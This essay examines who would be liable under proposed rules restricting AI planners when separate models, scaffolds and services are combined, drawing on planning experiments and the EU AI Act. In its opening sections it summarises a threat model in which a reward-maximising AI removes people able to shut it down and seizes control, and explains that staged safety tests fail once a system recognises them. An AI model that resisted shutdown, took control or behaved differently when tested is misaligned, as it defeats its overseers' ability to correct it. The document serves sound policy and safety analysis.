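# Who answers when separate AI components combine into a planner

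## The restriction, the parties and three cases

A planning restriction is a rule that would forbid or limit planners, which are AI systems that generate possible courses of action, score them by expected outcome and select among them. So far such rules exist only as researchers' proposals.

Few AI products have a single maker. One organisation trains a model, another may run it on its servers, and others write the software that turns its answers into actions. The combined system can plan even if the model does not plan when tested alone. If a planning restriction became law, a regulator or court would have to decide which of these parties had broken it. The decision would depend largely on the rule's wording, and the proposed wordings differ.

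### Why restrict planning at all

The main argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, summarised it on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in September 2024. He argued that a very advanced system of this kind would be very good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising reward means removing threats to it, including people who can switch the system off. Cohen listed the assumptions behind the full argument: the system forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, does not rule out beforehand that tampering with its own reward signal would increase its reward, and can try such tampering with little loss. A successful takeover must also be possible. Anyone who rejects one of these assumptions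 can resist the conclusion, and Cohen did not claim that companies are likely to build systems that meet them all.

The time horizon matters because a system with a short one has little to gain from seizing control. Cohen designed a "boxed myopic" agent, which works with a person in a sealed room and seeks only the reward of the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so influencing the outside world cannot increase the agent's reward. Cohen conceded that such an agent would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also lists a short planning horizon among the ways to reduce the danger. It goes further by proposing a "Scientist AI" that explains events and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals in the world.

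Cohen argues for a ban, rather than the kind of safety test that cars and medicines undergo before release, on the grounds that nobody can safely run the decisive test. Giving a system a real opportunity to escape human control is too dangerous, and a staged opportunity works as a test only if the system doesn't recognise that it is staged. Even if researchers showed for years that staged tests work on the best systems available, the tests would still fail on the first system able to recognise them.

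### Long-term planning agents

The best-known proposal is *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a short article in *Science* whose authors include Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. It concerns long-term planning agents (LTPAs). An LTPA is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

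The ban would apply only to systems that meet that definition and exceed a certain level of capability. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a notice from the Berkeley institute where Cohen was a research fellow, quotes the central demand: "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The article also proposes strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and mandatory reporting so that regulators can stop unlawful development early.

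Because safety tests are unreliable on this account, regulators would judge whether an LTPA is "sufficiently capable" by the resources used to make it. They would treat it as dangerous if its makers trained it with enough resources that it might have the dangerous capabilities. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, points out that the proposal's only specific measure is training compute, the number of calculations used in training. On the podcast, Cohen called the measure crude and did not commit to a figure. He accepted that the ban would stop some harmless systems, and said that legislators should relax it once science can show which LTPAs are safe.

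Cohen would also exempt systems that purely imitate humans, reasoning that a better imitation of a person is still about as competent as that person. Suppose someone writes a program that has an exempt model that imitates human writing draft and grade a thousand plans, and the program then acts on the best one. The finished system no longer imitates anybody, although neither the model nor its training compute has changed. It does use more inference compute, the calculation spent on running a model after training. Osogami's main objection to training thresholds is that much of the reasoning ability of recent agents comes from inference compute.

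### Limits on autonomy and on agency

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) had already treated agency as a matter of degree in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They named four characteristics that increase it: how little the operator specifies about how to reach a goal, how directly the system affects the world without a human in between, how far it behaves as if pursuing a measurable objective, and how much it plans for the long term. They insisted that calling a system agentic shifts no responsibility away from people. If agency comes in degrees, a legislator has to choose a threshold, and two proposals from 2025 suggest where to set it.

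Osogami would limit how long agents may act without a human, "regardless of how they are developed". In the simplest version, regulators allow sequences of T autonomous actions once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 carries very low risk. After T actions, the agent must stop or consult a person. Developers or deployers would file the proposed limit, a list of the actions open to the agent, and the evidence from shorter sequences. Osogami extends the idea to groups of agents by counting their actions together in one graph.

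This proposal doesn't require anyone to determine where in a system the planning happens, which is an advantage when several parties have supplied the parts. But it restricts autonomy more than planning. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects outside the system, such as calls to other software, and leaving out internal reasoning steps. A system could then compare a million plans internally, carry out the best one in three moves, and stay within the limit.

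In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) propose measuring agency itself in systems built on large language models. They divide it into preference rigidity (keeping the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (proceeding without human oversight) and goal persistence (pursuing a goal despite obstacles). Probes, which are simple classifiers, would measure these properties from a model's internal activity, and the same technique would let an operator turn each property up or down. Regulators could then require testing, cap agency at lower levels in sensitive fields, and prohibit further development or deployment of systems above a set ceiling. Boddy and Joseph say the approach still needs empirical validation.

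They call agency a property of the system, but they use probes that examine the model, which could miss agency that depends on the system's other parts. A program outside the model can store a goal in a file and give it to the model again at every step. The whole system can then persist in the goal even if the model itself shows little persistence. An experiment could test whether the probes would detect this, but the paper reports no such experiment.

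No jurisdiction appears to have adopted a planning restriction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) examines four existing regimes. Three of them, covering UK content platforms, data protection and UK financial services, are aimed at organisations that use AI. The fourth, the EU AI Act, also imposes duties on those who develop and supply AI. Four regimes are a small sample, but the AI Act shows how one legislature divided duties along a chain of suppliers. The Act does not restrict planning, but it uses the same compute proxy. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many distinct tasks) has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the model's provider then takes on extra duties.

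### The model test and the system test

A planning restriction can apply to a model or to the finished system built around it. In a model test, an examiner gives the model tasks on its own, without added memory, tools or repeated calls, and checks whether it generates, scores and selects plans. A model is compliant if it does not meet the restriction's definition of a planner in this test. In a system test, the examiner runs the finished product with everything attached, including the scaffold, which is the software around the model that calls it repeatedly, stores results, gives it tools and determines what happens next.

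The two results can differ by design. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a predictor that is indifferent to the consequences of its predictions, and places any agency in scaffold code or human processes outside it. The predictor would pass a model test. The whole system could still search databases and gather information, and whether it passed a system test would depend on what the scaffold did with that information. The paper presents the separation as a safety feature because the system's goals are then written in code that people can audit, rather than hidden in the model's learned weights. This is a fair argument for treating a system more leniently if its scaffold has been audited, but a weak one if it has not.

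The model test also has borderline cases. Companies now train reasoning models specifically to work through many steps before answering, and Osogami counts searching for and planning sequences of actions among the abilities involved. A strict examiner might find that some of these models are planners even with nothing attached. The question of assembly hardly arises for those models, since the developer has already built the planner, but it is difficult for models that pass the test.

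### The parties, and what a rule forbids them to do

The model developer trains the model. An API provider runs a model on its own servers and answers requests that other people's software sends through an application programming interface. The provider is often the developer, but it can be a separate cloud company. The assembler joins components into a working planner. "Assembler" is a convenient label, not a legal term, and an assembler can be a large company or one person at home. The other parties are the people who use the finished system and those whom Reed and colleagues call recipients, who experience its actions but had no part in producing them.

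The legal meaning of "deployer" is not settled. For Reed and colleagues, a deployer adapts a model for a particular purpose and stands between developer and user. In the AI Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system (a working product, as opposed to a bare model) under their own authority, except in purely personal activity. Someone who adapts a model and sells the resulting product is usually a "provider" under the Act, or more exactly a downstream provider. A planning restriction that bound "deployers" without defining the term would therefore apply to a product's maker under the first definition and to its customers under the second.

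"Developer" has the same problem. The *Science* article demands that developers not build capable LTPAs. A company that turns somebody else's model into a planner is covered if "developer" means whoever builds the LTPA, but not if it means whoever trains the model.

The activity a law restricts matters as much as the system it restricts. The article refers to building. On the podcast, Cohen said that the law should stop people developing LTPAs, and later that people should not be allowed to run algorithms that could, given enough compute, produce arbitrarily competent plans. A ban on running such algorithms would also cover users who never built anything. Boddy and Joseph's ceiling covers development or deployment. Other laws regulate supply (making something available to others) or putting into service, which under the AI Act includes starting to use a system oneself.

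### Three cases

The same compliant model can become part of a planner in different ways. The three hypothetical cases below differ in who assembles the planner.

**Case 1.** A company pays for access to a compliant model, wraps it in a planning scaffold and sells the resulting product under its own name to manage purchasing for factories. The scaffold has the model propose twenty ways to meet a production target and estimate the result of each. The scaffold then picks the option with the highest estimate, places the first order and starts again when conditions change.

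**Case 2.** A private user writes a short script that does much the same with the same model, for a personal project. The user doesn't sell anything or tell anyone about the script. The script may send its requests to an API provider, which could in principle notice a pattern in them, or it may run a downloaded copy of the model on the user's own computer, with no API provider involved.

**Case 3.** Three organisations each run one system. The first system publishes possible delivery routes, the second forecasts the cost of any route it receives, and the third books the route with the lowest forecast cost. None of the three both generates and scores options, so each would pass a system test by itself, but together they form a planner when connected. The organisations may have agreed to connect them, or the systems may have begun exchanging data without any agreement.

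Under a rule with a model test, nobody is in breach in any of the cases, because the model passes. The table gives the most likely answers for a rule with a system test, assuming the planner is capable enough to fall under the ban.

| What the rule forbids | Case 1: company product | Case 2: private script | Case 3: joint planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a planner | The company | The user | Unclear: each organisation developed only a part |
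| Supplying a planner | The company | Nobody, unless the user shares the script | Nobody supplied the whole |
| Putting a planner into service | The company or its customers, depending on the definition | The user, unless the rule exempts private activity | Unclear: each organisation started only its own system |
| Using a planner | The customers, and the company if it runs the product for them | The user, with the same possible exemption | Unclear: each organisation uses the joint result, none runs all of it |

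The model developer is not in the table, and neither is an API provider that only answers requests, because each has supplied a component rather than a planner. To cover them, a legislator would need to add a prohibition or duty, such as a ban on supplying a model that others can easily turn into a planner, or a duty to watch for such use.

Every verb in the restriction is hard to apply to Case 3, and the definition of an LTPA adds to the difficulty because it covers algorithms *designed* to produce plans. If the organisations agreed to connect their systems, a court could perhaps find a design in the agreement, but if the systems became connected by accident, nobody designed the resulting planner. Osogami's count of joint actions needs either a central controller that tracks every agent or agents that report their actions to one another. Osogami writes that there is currently no solution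 for agents that come to collaborate by chance.

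## How parts that do not plan become a planner

The product in Case 1 plans by repeating four steps. It proposes actions, scores them, selects the best and extends each of those by one more action. A compliant model can propose and score actions in response to small requests, and a few lines of ordinary code can select and extend them. Researchers have built such loops around unmodified models since 2023, and their experiments show roughly how much the loop adds.

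### The loop and its 260 calls

Suppose a factory that uses the Case 1 product needs steel for the next quarter, and the scaffold looks five actions ahead.

| Step | Component that does it | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The model | Each call returns one possible action, such as requesting a quote from a second supplier |
| Score | The model in a separate call, a different model, or a program such as a cost forecast | Each call returns one number for one candidate |
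| Select | The scaffold | It sorts the numbers and keeps the three best candidates |
| Extend | The scaffold, then the model again | It adds each surviving action to a stored history and requests actions that could follow |

At the first step, the scaffold collects ten candidate actions, scores them and keeps the best three. At the second step, it requests ten continuations of each, scores the resulting thirty candidates and again keeps three. The third, fourth and fifth steps repeat the second, which makes 10 + 4 × 30 = 130 candidates in total. The scaffold makes one call to propose each candidate and one to score it, for a total of 260 calls. It then picks the best of the last thirty sequences, each five actions long.

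An exhaustive search would be much larger. Ten options at each of five steps give 100,000 complete sequences, or 111,110 candidates counting partial sequences. The scaffold scores roughly one in 850 of these candidates, so the result depends heavily on whether the early scores favor the right options.

None of the 260 calls is a plan search by itself. Half request a single action and half request a single number. An API provider would see a series of ordinary requests. The scaffold contains no information about steel or suppliers and only sorts and stores the answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five parts in a well-known version of this loop: a generator, an evaluator, a value function, a language model and a search algorithm. The language model is one of these parts, although the generator and the evaluator usually rely on it.

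The number of calls depends on how the assembler divides the work. If one call lists ten continuations and a second call rates all ten, the same search takes 26 calls. A single call that lists ten options, rates them and names the best one fits the definition of a planner, although it looks only one step ahead. With a capable enough model, an assembler can request the entire search in one call. Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) reported in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* that an improved prompting method beat earlier methods and human baselines on planning benchmarks without any outside tools. In such a case, the user's prompt replaces the scaffold. An examiner testing a model would therefore have to decide how much work a single request may contain, and the result could depend on that decision.

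### What the first experiments measured

The 260-call example closely follows *Tree of Thoughts*, a method that Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) built around GPT-4 without retraining it. One test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. On 100 relatively hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain-of-thought prompting, which led it to write out its steps in order. It solved 74% with a loop that kept the best five partial solutions at each step, and 45% when the loop kept only the best one.

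The extra calls alone do not explain the gain. Yao and colleagues also let GPT-4 make 100 separate chain-of-thought attempts at each puzzle and counted the puzzle as solved if any attempt was right. GPT-4 solved 49% of the puzzles this way, even though the attempts produced more text in total than the loop did. About 60% of the chain-of-thought attempts had already failed after the first step. The loop can drop a bad first step and continue from a better one, which a model writing straight through cannot do.

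Assembling the loop took little money or skill. The main Game of 24 and creative-writing experiments cost about $106, and the researchers adapted the method to new tasks with a few extra lines of code. The private user in Case 2 could afford this. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) includes Tree of Thoughts among the improvements people can make after training, though it requires a lot of computation when the model runs.

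In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) divided the work differently. GPT-4 translated a problem from plain English into a formal planning language, a conventional planning program called Fast Downward searched for a solution, and GPT-4 translated the result back. They tested the combination on 20 tasks in each of seven robot-planning domains. It found optimal plans for 90% of the block-stacking tasks and 85% of the storage tasks, compared with 15% and zero for GPT-4 alone. It solved none of the floor-painting tasks, where the translations tended to leave out necessary facts.

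One part of this design does plan by itself. Fast Downward searches through sequences of actions and can find an optimal one, but it accepts only problems that someone has already written in its formal language. GPT-4 did most of that writing, although a human expert still had to describe the available actions. A restriction based on training compute would not cover Fast Downward, because it is not a trained model. Liu and colleagues also tried Tree of Thoughts on the same tasks, but it mostly ran out of time because it needed so many model calls. It ranked partial plans reasonably well but often failed to detect when a plan had reached its goal.

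In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued that language models could neither plan nor check plans reliably. On average, only about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. They proposed a loop in which the model suggests a complete plan, separate programs check it for faults, and the model uses their criticism to try again. Within 15 rounds, success rose to 82% on a block-stacking problem and 70% on a logistics problem. It reached only about 10% on a version of the block problem with misleading names, because the checkers could approve only plans the model suggested, and the model rarely suggested anything close to a correct one.

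The same researchers denied that Tree of Thoughts was search in any deep sense and described it as a way to generate varied prompts. Their scientific objection is reasonable, but it would probably not help an assembler accused of building a planner, because a loop of guesses and checks can still meet the definition.

### Does a loop still help?

*Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate loop built around frontier models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In each round, a program selects an earlier answer, has the model either improve it or write a fresh one, scores the result, and uses the score to guide the next selection. The scores come from outside the model. In a programming task, the score might be the share of public test cases that the code passes. With the same computing budget, this loop consistently beat both repeated attempts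 and a standard tree search on coding and engineering tasks.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports a contrary result. Huang and colleagues gave small open models files for recording possible next states, states already visited, dead ends and candidate answers, along with instructions to search step by step. For seven of the eight models that could operate this scaffold, it did no better overall than letting the model reason at length. The scaffold of Misaki and colleagues supplied an independent score as well as storage and instructions, which may explain the difference in results, but the tasks and models differed too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

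Huang and colleagues also found that planning ability in these models is better described as two abilities than as one. The first is judging whether an action is possible and what it would change. The second is judging which states are reachable at all and what must happen on the way to them. In the statistical model that best fitted their 1,040 test questions, the chance of a correct answer is the product of two probabilities, one for each ability:

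P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns the difference between them into a probability. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, their product is only 0.18, so a strong first ability cannot make up for a weak second one. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly changed the second. A scaffold that only gives such a model more time to think may therefore not fix its main weakness.

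Joining models to conventional planning programs can also slow planning down. *SokoBench* (2026) had reasoning models formulate box-pushing puzzles for a planning program to solve, much as in LLM+P, and found this considerably slower than letting the models reason alone.

### Models that already plan

Osmond and Jego (2026) argue in *Mind the Gap* that agency comes entirely from the architecture around a model. On their account, a state-of-the-art model that only answers prompts has no agency, while a smaller, older one becomes highly agentic when it runs in a loop with permission to change a database. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, likewise treat an agent as a system rather than a model, and list planning among the functions that set it apart. This view is persuasive about acting, since a model without tools cannot place an order for steel, but less so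 about planning, because the strongest models now produce long plans without a loop around them.

The clearest evidence comes from Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They gave models 360 newly generated planning tasks without tools and checked every answer with a separate program. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. When the researchers replaced all meaningful names with random strings, Gemini still solved 231, so it is hard to argue that it was only recalling familiar examples. These results make the claim that language models cannot plan out of date.

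The set-up comes close to a model test, and a strict examiner would probably classify Gemini 3.1 Pro as a planner. There is room for doubt because Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, so the tasks did not require a model to compare plans and choose the one with the better outcome. In block-stacking tasks, Gemini's written reasoning often followed a well-known recipe of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Following a recipe can solve a planning task without scoring any alternatives. These benchmarks measure whether a plan works, but a planning restriction concerns how the system arrives at it, so an examiner would have to read the model's reasoning, where available, or set tasks in which no standard recipe gives the best answer.

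### Two scaffolds around GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent difference between scaffolds appears in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

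| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are Astra's best results in the Standard scaffold and the Provider Adapter. At equal reasoning effort, the gap between the scaffolds ranges from 36 to 81 points across the settings in the table. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to none than in the Standard scaffold at maximum effort. The article also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two scores came from different scaffolds.

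Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the scaffold retained its reasoning and condensed its history. Under the official settings, the model lost its private reasoning after every move and had to interpret the game again. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support the general point that memory matters a great deal.

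The safest reading of these results is that software with no search procedure of its own can greatly improve a model's performance on tasks that involve planning. As ARC Prize describes them, neither scaffold generates alternative moves, scores them or selects among them. The Provider Adapter mainly changes what the model can remember, so the extra points are not evidence that the scaffold did the planning. The score doesn't measure planning separately either, because the benchmark also tests exploration, modelling the environment and choosing a goal.

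The model test examines a model without added memory, so it is hard to apply to a model that keeps its private reasoning during a conversation. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to do this. A regulator could treat the retained reasoning as part of the model or as part of the scaffold, and might reach opposite verdicts on the same product depending on the choice. The choice would also affect which company is considered to have built the relevant part, since the API provider often supplies this feature.

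### Can a developer make a compliant model?

If frontier models already plan in their own reasoning, a developer would have to make a compliant model deliberately, by training it differently or by limiting what it can do.

The most promising approach is to leave out the training that teaches a model to reason at length. Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 solved none of their 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. They think the last jump probably came from GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. Developers can clearly build and sell models near the GPT-4.1 level, and these would come much closer to passing a model test. But developers would give up the other benefits of reasoning training, which could be a serious commercial loss. The approach also does little to prevent people from assembling a planner out of such models. GPT-4 is a model of this kind, and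 Tree of Thoughts raised its success rate on a puzzle from 4%, when it worked in one pass, to 74%.

A developer could instead keep the capable model and restrict its reasoning at run time. Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, which casts doubt on this approach. The result suggests that the setting is weak evidence of compliance. It doesn't prove that the setting leaves planning intact, because the benchmark covers more than planning and the model may have done some of its reasoning in its visible notes. A run-time limit also depends on who runs the model, since a user with a downloaded copy can probably remove it.

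Training the model to refuse requests for plans would help against users who openly ask for one. It would do little against the 260-call scaffold, because its requests look like everyday requests for advice or an opinion. A model that refused to suggest one next action or rate one option would be of little use.

Letting a model write and run code creates another gap. In a separate ARC Prize test, Astra had a protected workspace where it could run programs, and it wrote its own search algorithms and planners for the games. In one maze game, it built a route-finder, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. Weaker models can also contribute code. Kambhampati and colleagues found that language models could write many of the checking programs for their travel-planning loop. To close this gap, a developer would have to stop the model from writing search algorithms, including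 those taught in introductory programming courses.

A model may also pass the test despite having the relevant ability. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The classifier was right 66% of the time on average, while the models' own stated judgements were right only 50% of the time. The models' internal activity seems to have contained some useful information that their answers did not reflect. A later user might find a prompt or a training method that gets the models to use it in their answers.

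Making a model that passes a model test therefore looks feasible, but the model would be considerably less useful. Making one that stays harmless when a competent assembler adds a loop looks much harder, though none of these experiments tested a model designed to do so.

### Taking the parts away one at a time

An investigator trying to find which component made the steel-buying product a planner might remove each in turn. Without the model, the scaffold has nothing to sort. Without the scorer, it has 130 suggestions and no basis for choosing among them. Without the selection step, the number of sequences grows tenfold at every step until the budget runs out. Without the stored history, each call starts from the beginning and the product never gets past single actions. But without the tool that places orders, the product can still plan, though it can't carry out the plan.

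Each part is a cause of the five-step plan under the usual "but for" test, because the plan would not have been produced without it. Yet no part could produce the plan by itself. The published experiments show the same pattern, though removing a part usually reduces performance rather than causing complete failure.

| Experiment | Complete system | Part removed or replaced | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
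| Tree of Thoughts, crosswords (correct words) | 60% | No pruning of branches that look hopeless | 41.5% |
| | | No backtracking | 20% |
| Tree of Thoughts, Game of 24 | 74% | GPT-3.5 scores instead of GPT-4 | 64% |
| | | GPT-3.5 proposes instead of GPT-4 | 31% |
| | | No loop, chain of thought only | 4% |
| LLM+P, block stacking (optimal plans) | 90% | No planning program | 15% |
| | | No worked example in the prompt | 0% |

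The last row shows that the "but for" test excludes little. Without one short example of a problem and its translation, LLM+P failed in all seven domains. If a user supplied that example, those few lines were as necessary to the result as GPT-4 was. Whether a part is necessary can also vary by task. In the crossword experiment, the version without pruning found solutions to three puzzles that the full system could not solve within its limit of 100 steps.

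An investigator might then try to measure how much each part contributed, using the Game of 24 results. With chain of thought and no loop, GPT-3.5 solved 3% of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 4%. With the loop, they solved 19% and 74%. Compared with GPT-3.5 without a loop, switching to GPT-4 adds 1 percentage point, adding the loop adds 16, and doing both adds 71, so 54 points appear only when both are present. Splitting those 54 points evenly would credit 28 points to GPT-4 and 43 to the loop, but an even split is only an accounting convention. The results are equally consistent with assigning all 54 to the model developer or all 54 to the assembler.

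The "but for" test gives a reason to excuse each supplier whose part has a substitute. If the assembler could have bought a similar model from another developer, the planner would have existed without this developer's model. The same is true of a scaffold that anyone can copy from published code. Yet the planner could not exist without some model and some scaffold. When planning spans several organisations, the same problem involves more parties.

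Causation can identify the possible defendants, but a legislator needs a further criterion to choose one of them, such as which party knew what the finished system would do, or which could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

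## How the EU AI Act divides duties along the chain

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role and by the purpose of the finished product, which largely avoids the need to trace causes. The supplier of a model, the supplier of a finished system and the organisation that uses the system each have their own duties. None of these duties depends on whether the system plans, so neither the company in Case 1 nor the private user in Case 2 takes on extra duties because of the planning. A legislator drafting a planning restriction would probably still borrow from the Act, because it already distinguishes those who supply components from whoever combines them.

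### Models, systems and agents

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, and an AI agent usually falls under both. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, "agent" is not a legal category. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, and it counts as an AI system because it usually has an interface. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent built on another company's model consists of two regulated objects, which can have different providers. In Case 1, the two objects are the language model and the finished purchasing product.

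The model's provider must write technical documentation for the authorities and tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits. It must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on general-purpose models, these duties normally apply if training took more than 10^23 calculations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how.

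The Act comes closest to regulating planning when it classifies models as posing systemic risk. The Commission can designate a model as posing such risk even if its training stayed below the threshold of 10^25 calculations. In its answer on agents, the Commission notes that a model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation. A provider could therefore face extra duties because its model handles tools well, even if the model passed a planning test. Designation creates duties only for the model's provider, not for a company that adds a scaffold.

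The Commission says its thinking on agents is preliminary. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has asked for outside help to evaluate the safety and security of agents.

### The purpose of a system matters more than its design

The Act's heaviest duties for systems apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is such a product itself. It is also normally high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use in one of eight fields, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document it in detail, establish before release that it meets the requirements, and register it in an EU database.

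Buying steel for a factory is not among the listed uses, so the Case 1 product would most likely avoid these duties. Suppose the company instead sold the product, with the same model, scaffold and 260 calls, to compare ways of filling a vacancy and choose whom to interview. It would plan in the same way but would be high-risk, because the list includes recruitment.

This makes the high-risk category a poor basis for a planning restriction, because a restriction that copied the Act's list of uses would miss many of the systems that worry Cohen. His argument is about what a very capable planner might do to protect its reward, and it could have as much opportunity to do that in a purchasing system as in a recruitment system.

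*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that, under the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider excluded high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, from the instructions to the contracts. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable. A planning restriction could treat suppliers the same way, so that a company that advertised its software's ability to compare strategies could not rely on a line in its terms of service forbidding customers to plan with it.

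Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary of the same draft, adds that a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person is involved in the decisions. Under the draft, linked systems would also be assessed as one if they serve a single high-risk purpose.

Some duties apply to systems that are not high-risk. Article 50 requires a system that deals directly with people to disclose that it is an AI. If the purchasing product emailed a sales representative for a quote, the company might have to design it to identify itself as an AI in the email. Seyfarth's *European Commission Press Release* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidelines on Article 50, notes an exception for some machine-to-machine output that no person sees. That exception might cover an order sent straight to the supplier's software, even though an order commits the factory to far more than a request for a quote does.

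### Building a new system or changing an existing one

The company in Case 1 is a provider as Article 3 of the Act defines the term. The definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The company meets this definition because it built a scaffold around somebody else's model and sold the result as its own product.

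The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe the same division. The developer that first supplies the model in the EU is responsible for it, and the company that integrates it into a product must follow the rules for AI systems.

Article 25 deals with people who take over a system that is already on the market. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the text as amended on 27 July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

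- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the duties differently
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk

If a staffing agency bought the steel-purchasing product and adapted it to choose job candidates, the agency would become a provider because it changed the product's purpose. A consultancy that sold the agency's version under its own brand would also become a provider. For some regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, the product's manufacturer is the provider of a safety component if the component is sold or put into service under the manufacturer's name.

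Substantial modification is the hardest of the three to apply to a planner. Roughly, it means a change that the original provider did not foresee when assessing the product and that affects the product's compliance or purpose. A scaffold that stores notes and past results can gradually change how a product behaves, even if nobody edits the code. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The Act seems to make the original provider responsible for changes it foresaw, but it is less clear who is responsible when a product changes itself in a way the provider did not foresee.

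How much help a new provider receives also depends on whether it changed an existing system or built a new one. Article 25 lets someone who changes an existing system demand cooperation from its original provider, but someone who builds a high-risk product around a bare model has to rely on the model's documentation and a written agreement with the developer. Two companies selling almost identical products could therefore have different rights to information.

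It is also uncertain whether a service that adds memory and tools to a model counts as a model or a system under the Act. The Commission's guidelines treat an API as one way to supply a model. But a service that also keeps conversation history, runs code and calls other software has much of what would make it a system. If it is a system, a customer who repurposes it for a high-risk use falls under Article 25.

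### What the original provider still owes

When a third party becomes the provider by one of the three routes, the original provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Under the amended Article 25, this cooperation can include supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing.

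Gardhouse and colleagues give a good reason for this duty. A model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when the model runs with a particular scaffold, tools and setting. The developer usually has more technical expertise, while the companies further down the chain better understand how the model is used. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the amended article a partial answer, since it requires cooperation after the purpose has changed.

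The original provider's duty to help its successor does not apply if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A fair argument for this exception is that, without it, anyone could buy an ordinary product, put it to a use its maker had ruled out, and then demand the maker's documentation and testing access. But the exception also gives every cautious supplier a reason to add such a ban to its terms. A successor who ignores the ban still has all the duties of a high-risk provider and must fulfil them without help from the company that knows the system best.

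A planning restriction with the same exception would encourage suppliers to write in their terms that customers must not build planners, which is easy to write and prevents very little. A legislator could require suppliers to take some technical precaution before relying on the exception, or could keep the duty to share safety information regardless of the terms. The second option seems better, because information about failure modes is most useful when somebody has already ignored the terms.

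### Suppliers of tools and other parts

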